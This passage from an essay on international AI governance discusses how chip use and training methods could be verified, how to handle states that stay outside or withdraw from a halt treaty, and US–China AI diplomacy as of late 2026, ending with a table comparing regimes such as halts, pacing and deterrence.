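4. Whistleblowers report what the other methods have missed.

The methods support one another. If a satellite image shows cooling equipment at an undeclared site, the other side can demand a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice to a place of its choosing. If an engineer reports that chips have vanished from a registered site, inspectors know to start counting there. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, describes a joint technical office that would receive narrow, tamper-evident records of chip use and compare them with the chip register. The members would agree in advance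 on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still concluded that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative advances. Some would work with existing hardware, while others would need large investments in monitoring equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats computing power as something governments can check. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is harder to distinguish safe from dangerous uses of the same chips.

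Algorithms are harder to check than chips because a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads and on a few machines. Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose it. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a data centre with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but a research team of 20 would have only 18%. These figures are probably far too high for a police state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests.

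Scher and colleagues propose a list of approved training methods, in addition to interviews with AI researchers. Anyone training a model above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar one would have evidence of illegal research. This would make it risky to use a stolen or forbidden method openly, though inspectors would still miss a method that its inventors used only in secret.

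### States that stay outside or leave

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might not survive if one outsider built superintelligence. They regard that outcome as comparable to a large nuclear war. Their draft agreement would deny non-members chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions. If an outsider still continued, members could take stronger measures to disrupt its work, and in his talk Scher lists destroying its infrastructure as one possibility. A halt would therefore share deterrence's threat of sabotage and some of its risk of war.

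Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a member of the nuclear treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

A member that withdraws could be more dangerous than a country that never joined, because it may take many chips with it. Members can leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI treaty could move much faster. Using all its chips, the Colossus 2 data centre in the United States could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used, in less than a month, whereas Horinger in China would need about a year. If the AI treaty also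 required three months' notice, the United States could complete the run before its withdrawal took effect, and China would know this before it signed.

Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips in place makes such a breakout quick. If members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. As a compromise, they propose gathering the chips at monitored sites, where other members could see a breakout beginning and disable the equipment. Members could also keep most of the chips switched off, or agree that chips stay under inspection for years after a country leaves, though a country willing to break the treaty could ignore that rule too.

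### Approving new models without giving away methods

Any regime that allows some development has to decide which new models are safe, and the people who decide may learn how their rivals build them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take storage devices with them, but they could remember what they read. Every member would also learn which methods work from the list of approved methods.

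This would matter little under a halt, because the permitted models are small and use known methods. It becomes a serious problem when governments want to lift the halt, or if they choose pacing, because inspectors would then examine the world's most advanced models. Amodei's evaluators can have an employee's access to an American company because they answer to American law. Neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors that much access to its best laboratory.

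To avoid this, each country could examine its own companies and share only the results. That would protect the methods but give the other side much weaker evidence. A joint laboratory would leave the partners with no secrets to protect from each other, but each would first have to hand over its best work. Scher and colleagues imagine that a halt could end with a single AI project under global monitoring. That would avoid the problem, but the members would still have to agree on who controlled the result.

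### Where politics stood in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. They agreed to create a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

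Neither the United States nor China agreed at the Trump-Xi summit to limit its own AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists competition over technology among the questions the summit left unresolved. Seven weeks later, the United States tightened its controls on chips for Chinese companies.

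The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, said before the talks that nobody should expect a treaty, but that both governments should discuss their shared fear of losing control of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests mutual understandings that stop short of formal commitments. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly expects each country to reduce the risks for its own security, and the most important decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them.

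In the United States, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, and it covers AI in general despite its name. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

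Congress has considered stronger measures but has not passed any. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. According to Transformer, by December members had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first essay on pacing, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his latest proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

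### What is feasible and what is likely

A regime can be technically feasible, meaning that it would work if governments wanted it, and still be politically unlikely. For example, Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that the political will did not exist. The judgements in this table are rough, especially those about politics.

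| Design | Who must join | Hidden development it could survive | Technically feasible? | Politically likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nearly every country | Almost none | For some years, but not indefinitely | Very unlikely |
| Temporary halt | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Small models, but not a hidden site with thousands of chips | Probably, if it began soon | Unlikely unless leaders become much more worried |
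| Verified pacing | American frontier companies, and later China | Anything well behind the leaders | Yes within one country, harder between rivals | Voluntary steps have begun, but a law is uncertain |
| Non-proliferation | The United States and allies that make chips | Projects that are years behind | Partly, and less so as methods improve | Export controls exist, but a treaty is unlikely |
| Deterrence | Nobody has to sign | Small projects, unless one of them reaches AGI | Only against large, visible projects | It could arise without anyone agreeing to it |
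| Resilience | Each country for itself | Any amount of ordinary misuse that defenders can handle | Against many kinds of misuse, but not an uncontrolled superintelligence | Likely, though probably slow and incomplete |

Governments could combine several of these regimes. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent. The incident channel with China and the outside auditors at American companies could be part of that first stage, even if governments didn't intend them as steps towards a treaty.

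In a staged approach, the later stages may become harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and methods to improve while governments wait. They think governments probably had no large secret data centres in 2025, but could build them as they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. A frightening accident might make a halt politically possible, but by then there could be too many untracked chips for inspectors to find.
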